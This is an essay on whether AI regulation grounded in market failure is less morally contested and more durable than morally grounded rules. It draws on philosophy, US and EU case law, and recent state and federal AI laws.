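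### Is an author harmed when a model learns from her book?

AI developers have trained models on millions of published works, mostly without paying for them. Suppose Nora writes a tax guide for freelancers. The guide takes $15,000 worth of her time and would normally earn her $20,000. A model trained on it answers readers' questions so well that she earns only $12,000.

Nora has lost $8,000, but she would have lost the same amount if a rival had read her guide, learned from it and written a better one, and nobody would call that a market failure. Her loss is an externality if she has a right to control what a model learns from her work, and ordinary competition if she doesn't. If the model had cost her no sales, her only complaint would be that she wasn't paid for something useful, and that complaint also depends on whether she had a right to charge for that use.

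Nora does have one efficiency argument that doesn't require settling this. She is in the same position as the newspaper that lost readers to AI summaries. She won't spend $15,000 worth of time on her next guide if she expects to earn only $12,000 from it. A $3,000 payment would be enough to get the guide written, but it would leave her $5,000 short of what she used to earn. The argument also justifies no payment for books that already exist, or to authors who would write without it. Many authors believe that developers owe them more than this, which is a claim about justice.

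US judges have disagreed about whether a model is like a rival author. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint that the model would generate competing works to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little effort. He still ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had presented too little evidence of damage to their market. Better sales figures would help Chhabria decide such cases but would not settle his disagreement with Alsup about which lost sales an author can complain of.

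Bargaining costs make it more important who holds the right. If negotiating a licence costs $50 and a typical book is worth $10 to the developer, giving authors a right to refuse means that the developer leaves most books out, even where the author would have accepted $5. A collective licence, under which one body negotiates for thousands of authors, could lower the cost. Parliaments and courts would still have to decide whether authors have a right to license in the first place.

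Under Claassen's test, the loss of an author's livelihood would be more serious than a small drop in a bestselling novelist's royalties. A drawback is that the test would also give a claim to Ann and the translator, whom the law doesn't normally protect from competition.

### Heath's morality for markets

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers the best-known defence of efficiency as a moral standard for business. Endörfer and Larue sum up his theory in the motto "Do not exploit market failures." Heath argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition turns their efforts into benefits for everybody, and that a company loses this justification when it profits from a market failure, because it doesn't provide the benefit.

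*Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists the duties that follow from Heath's view. Companies should reduce the harm they do to outsiders and the information gap between themselves and their customers. They should not put up barriers to new competitors or oppose regulation that corrects market failures. An AI developer therefore acts wrongly if it hides a known flaw or lobbies against a rule requiring it to disclose the flaw, even if doing so is legal. The economic and moral reasons to regulate such conduct coincide.

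Heath claims that efficiency is less controversial than equality, because a change that benefits everybody does "not necessarily create an oppositional constituency". He does not claim that efficiency is free of morality. The reviewer doubts that he has avoided controversy, since the words "better off" and "worse off" already assume some values.

Endörfer and Larue make a more damaging objection. Heath concedes that no real market reaches the ideal, and relies instead on the fact that voluntary trades benefit both sides. But the monopolist who sold 40 subscriptions at $60 also left its buyers better off than they would have been without the product. If mutual benefit is enough to justify a trade, Heath has no clear reason to condemn the monopolist. If it isn't, companies have to work out which prices and how much pollution would be efficient, and they rarely have the information to do so.

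Endörfer and Larue keep Heath's focus on mutual benefit but add two moral limits. Companies should not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and should not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. The first limit would forbid the accurate but discriminatory hiring tool, which breaks none of Heath's duties. The second requires somebody to judge which harms are significant, so the revised theory openly relies on moral judgements that Heath hoped to avoid.

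Heath also admits that a company would soon go out of business if it respected all of these duties while its rivals did not. He thinks the company is still bound by them. This competitive disadvantage is a reason for legislators to write the duties into law.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

People can support the same law for different reasons, as a Catholic and a follower of Pettit might both oppose secret surveillance of workers. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes this as normal in law, where judges and citizens often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. He considers such agreements an important source of stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect.

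People could agree on a rule that developers must report serious incidents, even if their reasons differ. An economist can support it because buyers lack information, and others can support it because powerful companies should answer to the public. But they may disagree about how to apply it. If the regulator can investigate only half the reports, the economist would start with the costliest incidents, while others might start with those that affected people who had no choice about using the system.

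Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains that Sunstein also covers the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Nora and the developer, for instance, could agree that companies should pay for the harm they do to others.

The philosopher John Rawls hoped for a deeper agreement than one on particular results. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He also argued that citizens settling fundamental questions should rely on reasons that others can reasonably be expected to accept, even if those others reject their religion or philosophy. He called this public reason, and thought citizens owe it to each other because the law binds them all.

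Public reason supports much of the market-failure case, since almost anyone can accept that buyers should know about a dangerous flaw. It also allows moral reasons that people of very different beliefs can accept. Equal treatment is one, so it supports a ban on racial discrimination in hiring at least as well as efficiency supports a disclosure rule. An argument that rests only on a religious teaching would not qualify. Some economic arguments may fail Rawls's test too, since Rosa could reasonably reject a rule that exposes her conversations if its justification is that her privacy is worth only $10.

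### Korinek's case for using both

Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, follows Sen in treating economic and ethical value as complementary. Prices contain useful information about what people want and what is scarce, but they omit whatever people don't trade. Korinek therefore wants to use ethical values to account for what prices omit, and relies only on values that a vast majority of people share.

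His first example is job losses from automation. An economist might at first approve of them because they free workers for more useful tasks, while an ethicist might condemn them because of the suffering they cause. He thinks that, on reflection, the economist would notice that workers can't fully insure against losing a job, and that a job provides friends, structure and status that they can't buy separately. The ethicist would notice that automation can make society much richer in the long run. Both could then agree that society owes displaced workers more than replacement wages.

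Korinek writes that economists have good tools for correcting externalities, such as taxes and tradable permits, but that these "require the political choice of what ethical values to assign to externalities". He also notes that economists often use "externality" for any gap between market value and society's values. That usage lets him discuss biased and manipulative AI systems as externalities, but it makes the economic case depend entirely on the moral one, so a legislator who relied on the economic case could not claim to be avoiding moral disputes.

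He also explains that people give prices too much weight because prices are clear and ethical values are vague, so values without a price tend to lose out.

### What the critics say prices leave out

Some critics think the problem lies in pricing itself, so better prices would not solve it. In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Anderson (1993) argues that people value things in several ways, and rejects cost-benefit analysis because it recognises only one. Her chapter on safety and the environment holds that human life and environmental quality are not mere commodities, and that treating them as such overlooks their proper role in public life.

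Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, make a similar case with examples. If people would pay $6.30 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, analysts value a life at $6.3 million, although nobody may buy the right to kill for that price or any other. They also report that a day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work, and drinking 20 litres of water with as much arsenic as US rules once allowed all carry about the same risk of death, slightly below one in a million. Most people want the government to deal with the water first, because nobody agreed to the arsenic. This is a strong objection to comparing risks by number alone, but a weaker one to the idea of market failure, because economists also distinguish between risks people choose and risks others impose on them.

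Their objection about citizens and consumers goes further. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would go skiing there if somebody built it. Similarly, a reader might use AI summaries every day and still vote for a law that makes AI companies pay for journalism. Data on the reader's clicks would show satisfaction with the summaries but not support for the law.

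Economists can answer part of the objection by noting that the wilderness and the journalism are public goods, and that people can be asked in a well-designed survey what they would pay if everybody else paid too. But Heinzerling and Ackerman also cite the philosopher Henry Richardson, who argues that such methods treat people's preferences as fixed in advance, although public debate can change them.

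Heath's *Cost-Benefit Analysis as an Expression of Liberal Neutrality* also defends the method as a way for the state to stay out of disputes about values. An official who counts what people would pay doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot for Bible study is worthier than one for flirting. This is an advantage over letting officials judge, but it makes the state neutral only between tastes, not between Rosa and Hugh.

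The LPE Project's *A Post-Neoliberal Regulatory Analysis for a Post-Neoliberal World* argues that cost-benefit analysis replaces ordinary people's values with those of economists. It cites polls in which large majorities oppose using wealth maximisation to guide regulation and would give up some economic growth for benefits such as safer drinking water. The polls are weaker evidence than they look, because people who would give up growth for safer water are willing to pay for it, and a good cost-benefit analysis would count that.

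### How much morality is left

The market-failure case always contains a moral premise, but how disputed that premise is depends on the claim.

| Economic claim | Moral premise it needs | How disputed the premise is |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden safety flaw cheats buyers | People should get what they think they are paying for | Hardly at all |
| An attack on a hospital harms outsiders | Patients have a right to safety from attack | Hardly at all |
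| A rule's benefits exceed its costs | A dollar counts equally whoever gains or loses it | Widely, when rich and poor are on different sides |
| A companion app manipulated its users | Their earlier wants count for more than their present ones | Widely |
| Training on books harms authors | Authors have a right to control what models learn from their work | Widely, including among judges |

For the first two claims, Heath is right that efficiency requires less agreement than most moral theories do. A Catholic, a libertarian and an economist can all accept the premise without agreeing on what makes a life good. For the other three, the economic vocabulary can hide a moral choice that many people would reject if they noticed it. A legislature that calls unpaid training an externality has already sided with the writers. It has to argue for that choice directly, because Nora loses the same $8,000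 whether or not she had a right to it.

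## Is regulation grounded in market failure more durable?

A legislator might accept that economic arguments contain moral premises and still prefer those arguments, hoping that the resulting laws will last longer. A narrow law can do more good than a broad one if it lasts long enough. Suppose a broad AI law does $80 million of good a year but has a 20% chance of repeal each year. It lasts five years on average and does $400 million of good in total. A narrower law that does $30 million of good a year, with a 5% chance of repeal, lasts 20 years on average and does $600 million. But if the broad law's chance of repeal were only 10%, it would do $800 million of good, more than the narrow law. The durability argument therefore depends on how much a law's justification affects its chance of repeal.

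A court can strike a law down, a new government can repeal it, or the facts can change until it no longer serves its purpose. A law that survives one of these threats may not survive another.

### What supporters of the economic approach claim

Three works come close to making the durability argument. Williamson, whose paper called AI regulation based on ethics a "false dawn", fears that such rules will last too long, rather than predicting that they will fall. He says they would "entrench a particular view of what is good" and slow the correction of mistakes. For example, a right to an explanation could deny patients a better diagnosis from a system that nobody can explain, although patients gladly accepted anaesthetics before anyone understood how the drugs worked.

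Broughel sets out four steps: show that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives, and rank them. He takes them mainly from Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 version of Circular A-4. He admits that regulators follow these steps inconsistently. He also wants regulators to choose in advance the data that will show whether a rule is working, which would make a failing rule easier to repeal.

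Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, comes closest to arguing that regulation grounded in market failure is more durable. He recommends adding cheap procedural safeguards, such as record-keeping, to existing laws. He calls this a Pareto principle for AI, after the rule of thumb that a small share of the effort produces most of the results (a different idea from Pareto efficiency). One example is an Illinois law that makes employers tell job applicants when they use AI, so that rejected applicants can bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law. He expects such safeguards to be sustainable because they support established law. But he also thinks that a regime that doesn't protect values could prove unsustainable, so he gives little support to leaving morality out.

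### What American courts strike down

In the United States, a law's justification matters most when the law restricts speech, and much of what AI developers sell is text. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so governments can ban it. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has also let governments require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, a much harder test in which the government must prove that it has a compelling reason and that the law is narrowly tailored to it.

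California failed that test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when the Court voted seven to two to strike down the state's ban on selling violent video games to children. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and the effects were small and similar to those of cartoons.

A year later, in *United States v. Alvarez*, the Court voted six to three to strike down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Congress had passed the law to protect the honour of real recipients. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower version that covers only people who tell the lie to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit. The new law is in effect a law against fraud, and it is still in force.

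These cases support the durability argument, but others don't. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. Disclosure rules have failed, especially where their purpose was moral. In 2014 and again in 2015, a federal appeals court barred regulators from making companies say that their products had not been found free of minerals that fund armed groups in Congo. The same court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, but Congress repealed them for beef and pork in 2015 after Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate with tariffs.

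On this record, a ban on false claims about an AI model's test scores would be fairly safe from being struck down under the First Amendment. A ban on chatbots that flatter lonely people would be more vulnerable, because a judge could treat it as a restriction on content. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Many moral rules avoid the problem because they regulate conduct. For example, the First Amendment doesn't protect an employer who uses software to reject applicants because they are women.

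### Why the European Union cannot ban ashtrays

The European Union can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to build a single market. The Tobacco Advertising case shows the limit of that power.

In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising. Germany sued, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the ban. The Court accepted that common rules on magazine advertisements could help trade, since a country with strict rules might otherwise keep out its neighbours' magazines. But it saw no such benefit in banning advertisements on posters, or on parasols and ashtrays in hotels. The EU had no power to harmonise national laws simply to protect health, and the Court would not let it use the single market as a pretext for doing so. In 2003 the EU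 passed a narrower ban, covering the press, radio, the internet and the sponsorship of cross-border events, which Germany challenged unsuccessfully.

The Court also held that legislators may treat public health as a decisive reason for what a law contains, if the law really removes barriers to trade. The European test therefore concerns barriers to trade rather than market failure. A ban on some AI system for purely moral reasons could pass it by replacing conflicting national bans, while a rule that helped customers check safety claims could fail because it did nothing for trade.

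Herbosch suggests that the AI Act may do little to harmonise the market, because it adds another layer of EU rules while national liability laws still differ so much. But this objection concerns the Act's results, while the Court mainly asks whether legislators had good reason to expect barriers to trade. They probably did, since 27 countries were free to write their own AI laws.

### What survives a change of government

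Executive Order 12866 has outlasted five changes of president, but this may have little to do with economics. Under the order, a central office reviews agencies' important rules before they take effect. This gives every president control over the agencies, and so a reason to keep the order even if they dislike economics.

The order's economic test is also loose. Agencies must identify the problem they want to solve, including market failures "where applicable", and they may issue any rule that a statute requires. If Congress passes a law for moral reasons, the agency carrying it out doesn't need to find a market failure. Nobody can sue an agency for breaking the order.

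Attempts to make the test stricter or clearer have not lasted. In 2007 President Bush amended the order so that agencies had to identify, in writing, the specific market failure or other problem behind each rule. President Obama revoked the amendment ten days after taking office.

Circular A-4, which tells agencies how to do the analysis, has had a similar history. The Bush White House issued it in 2003. The Biden White House replaced it in November 2023, and President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated less than 15 months later. The 2023 version recognised behavioural biases as a possible reason to regulate, which would have helped the case against manipulation. It also let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people, and it changed the discount rate, which determines how much a future benefit is worth today.

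Suppose an AI safety rule costs $300 million now and prevents $1 billion of harm to outsiders in 50 years. Today, that benefit is worth $1 billion divided by (1 + r)^50, where r is the discount rate.

| Version of Circular A-4 | Discount rate | Value of the benefit today | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2% | $372 million | Yes |
| 2003, lower rate | 3% | $228 million | No |
| 2003, higher rate | 7% | $34 million | No |

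Two administrations can agree that a harm is a market failure and still disagree about the rule because they discount future harms at different rates. Economists have arguments for each rate, but the choice also depends partly on how much people owe to future generations.

Individual rules are easier to remove than the order. In 2017 and 2018, Congress and President Trump cancelled 16 rules, most of them from the last months of Obama's presidency. One would have made internet providers ask customers before sharing their browsing histories. That rule addressed an information problem, since few customers know what their provider shares, but having an economic ground didn't prevent its cancellation. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump also cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results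 of their safety tests.

### What economists agreed on in July 2026

The durability argument assumes that economic premises are widely shared, and economists recently showed striking agreement about AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement with that title on July 13, 2026. Within days it had almost 2,000 signatures. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman among the signatories from the left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen among those from the right. Daron Acemoglu signed, although Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, has been puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too.

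The three-paragraph statement warns that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution, and calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. It names no market failure and proposes no rule. Axios explains that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague".

Even so, John Cochrane, a prominent free-market economist at the Hoover Institution, mocked the idea that policymakers must act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. A signatory who wanted compulsory testing and one who wanted only better statistics could both accept the text, but they would disagree about a bill. The aim of complementing human workers is also not obviously economic. Acemoglu supports it partly because he, like Pope Leo, thinks people should keep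 meaningful work.

### When the facts change

History offers examples of both kinds of law lasting and of both kinds falling.

| Main ground | Fell | Lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Federal control of airline fares and routes (1938–1978) | Disclosure by companies that sell securities (since 1933) |
| Moral | Prohibition of alcohol (1920–1933) | Limits on child labour (since 1938), the Civil Rights Act (since 1964) |

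Congress began to control airline fares and routes because it feared unrestrained competition would ruin a young industry. By the 1970s that fear was hard to defend. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were free of federal control, and they often charged about half as much as other airlines for similar distances. Supporters of deregulation could point to those fares, and Congress ended the controls in 1978.

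An economic ground can expire in this way because it is partly a claim about facts. In the earlier testing example, spending $4 a month on tests saved each customer $12. If assistants improved so much that the tests saved only $3, a rule requiring the tests would waste $1 a month per customer. Its supporters should then want to repeal it, so its lack of durability would be a merit. A ban on racial discrimination would not lose its justification in this way, because its supporters never said that it had to pay for itself.

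A law can also stay in force while it stops working. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the ability of a model at that threshold with only 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a registry to avoid this. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and tell it, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what risks they know of. The threshold for registration would move as the technology advanced. Companies that buy AI services would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. Governments already register cars, pesticides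 and securities, and new products don't make those registries obsolete. This supports Herbosch's preference for procedures, but the advantage comes from the form of the rule, and a registry could serve a moral purpose equally well.

Laws passed for moral reasons can also depend on facts. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal permission to change their voting rules, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The principle that people of all races should be able to vote was not in dispute.

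### Why the table proves little

Few laws rest on purely economic or purely moral grounds. The Yale economist Irving Fisher defended Prohibition by arguing that sober workers produce more. President Roosevelt presented the securities law as a matter of honesty as well as economics, because it put the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller.

The two lasting moral laws depended on Congress's power over trade between states. The Supreme Court struck down federal limits on child labour in 1918 and 1922, then upheld a third attempt in 1941 as a use of that power. In 1883 it had also struck down a ban on discrimination in hotels and theatres. When Congress tried again in 1964, it relied largely on its power over trade. The Court upheld the new ban, and said that the fact that Congress "was legislating against moral wrongs" did not make it less valid. Although the legal basis for both laws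 was commerce, few people would say that commerce is why voters have kept them.

The securities law has also lasted without clear proof that it works. The economist George Stigler reported in 1964 that investors in new shares had earned little more on average after the law than before it, though other economists disputed his methods.

A more basic problem is that the result depends on which examples are chosen. If we replaced the airline controls and Prohibition with food labelling and the ban on slavery, every law in the table would have lasted. A fair test would start from a complete list of important laws. Researchers would classify each law's ground without knowing what became of it, then count how many of each kind lasted. Suppose that 70% of economic laws and 50% of moral ones last 20 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers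 would need about 93 laws of each kind, and the table has five laws.

### Studies of repeal and of moral language

Larger studies of repeal weren't designed to compare moral grounds with economic ones. David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the US government agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) found that federal domestic programmes begun between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to end when the party that had created them lost seats in Congress. If the balance of power matters this much, a justification probably helps a law last most when it persuades the other party.

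Framing experiments test how moral and economic arguments affect people. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) gave nearly 4,800 American adults moral and non-moral arguments against hiring algorithms and crime surveillance technology. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them see the issue in more moral terms and less willing to compromise. The non-moral arguments made people see the issue in less moral terms.

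This result could support either side. A legislator who needs votes from both parties has reason to use economic arguments, because people who hear them remain open to a deal. But supporters may later have to defend the law, and those who refuse to compromise will fight harder to keep it.

People also judge politicians more harshly for abandoning a moral position than a practical one. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017) ran 15 studies in which about 5,500 participants judged leaders who had changed their minds. Participants thought a leader more hypocritical, and less worthy of support, if the original position had been moral rather than practical, even if they themselves agreed with the new position. A politician who called a ban on AI companions for children a moral duty would therefore find it harder to vote for repeal than one who had cited a cost-benefit study.

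These experiments measured reactions to short messages and invented or simplified cases. They don't show what happens to laws over 20 years, but they give no support to the idea that moral language makes a law fragile.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act at first looks like a strong example for the durability argument. The 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law made developers build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products (LexBlog). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, in what LawFuel describes as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, a magistrate judge froze the law's enforcement.

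Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, to take effect in January 2027. It removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). In place of that moral duty, disclosure rules will require companies to give people notice and explanations when automated tools play a material part in important decisions about them.

However, no court had ruled on the original law. LawFuel reports that the judge froze it at the joint request of the parties, including the state. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that Polis had been asking legislators to revise the law for two years. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that he had even supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Technology companies had warned that the law would drive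 business out of the state, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation. The replacement also dropped compulsory bias audits, so the duties it removed were expensive as well as morally grounded.

### California's training-data law

A second xAI lawsuit challenges California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). On March 4, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard its argument on November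 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The result may depend on which test the judges use, as Lawfare points out. The state needs to show very little if the summary is plain factual information about a product, but it may have to meet a version of strict scrutiny if the summary is something more. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled against another law that California had called a transparency law, which made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation.

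The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports AB 2013, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens" (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*). The appeal to consumers is probably safer in court, because the easier test grew out of cases about misleading consumers. To that extent, the durability argument is right about disclosure laws. But disclosure laws also face the trade-secret claim, which moral rules usually avoid. The more a disclosure reveals about how a developer built its model, the more the developer can say the state has taken from it.

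### Safety laws in California and New York

Two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener aimed to prevent AI catastrophes, so both rested mainly on harm to outsiders. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

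New York also lightened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $30 million, and Governor Hochul's changes cut the maximum to $3 million. In both states, the burden on developers shrank even though the economic grounds for regulation had not changed.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress could still preempt both laws. Herbosch recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can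 Erase State AI* (2026) points out that a year of attempts had not produced a statute.

One attempt to override a state anti-discrimination law relied on consumer protection. Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

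In June, two House members published a draft bill that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it included a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

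The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. These are the standard remedies for hidden information, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on them. The bill would leave state protections for children alone. Trump's order likewise exempted child safety from the national standard it asked Congress to write. The bill therefore threatens rules with an economic ground more than rules that protect children, the opposite of what the durability argument predicts. Supporters of a single national standard can reply that technical rules gain more from being uniform than child protections do.

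Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, now wants federal law to set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that state laws will keep differing after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If SB 53 survives because the majority changed, the election will have mattered more to its survival than its basis in market failure.

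### Delays in the European Union

The European Commission has retreated on both kinds of rule. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those duties exist largely to protect people's rights. The proposal kept the start date for most of the duties on general-purpose models, and those duties are mainly about documentation and risk. So far, this fits the durability argument.

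But in the same year the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have addressed hidden information by helping people harmed by AI obtain evidence from the companies responsible. The Commission saw no prospect that the member states and Parliament would agree on it. It said the high-risk duties were delayed because the technical standards were not finished. Companies had lobbied against both the directive and the high-risk duties.

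### The ground or the lobby?

A law's ground does not seem to decide whether it succeeds. SB 1047, which was grounded in market failure, fared worse than an Illinois law that rests on moral reasons and that companies found easy to comply with. Since January 2026, the Illinois law has banned the use of AI in employment decisions if the result is discriminatory. It requires notice to workers but no audits.

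| Main ground | Lighter burden on companies | Heavier burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | SB 53, which took effect in 2026 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
| Moral | Illinois's employment law, which took effect in 2026 | Colorado's 2024 Act, replaced before it began |

In these four cases, the burden a law places on companies predicts its outcome, but whether the law is grounded in market failure or moral reasons does not. We would expect this if companies fight hardest against the laws that cost them most. Because the four cases are hand-picked and Illinois's law is still young, they weaken the durability argument without refuting it.

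Companies also don't always agree about a law. Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with AB 2013 while xAI fights it, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. A law is more likely to survive when companies are divided over it, and disclosure rules may divide them more often because some developers already publish most of what the rules require. Laws with economic grounds could then survive more often without those grounds being the cause.

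A moral ground can also change the lobby's strength. Few companies want to be seen opposing the protection of children, which may explain why bills that would override state laws leave child protections in place. EPIC reports that 40 state attorneys general from both parties, along with hundreds of legislators and public interest groups, opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation. Many of them probably cared more about protecting residents than about efficiency.

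Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing laws that cost companies about the same but are justified on different grounds. Hadfield notes that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025. If researchers recorded each bill's justification and cost now, before its outcome is known, within ten years they would have a far better test than any table of famous laws.
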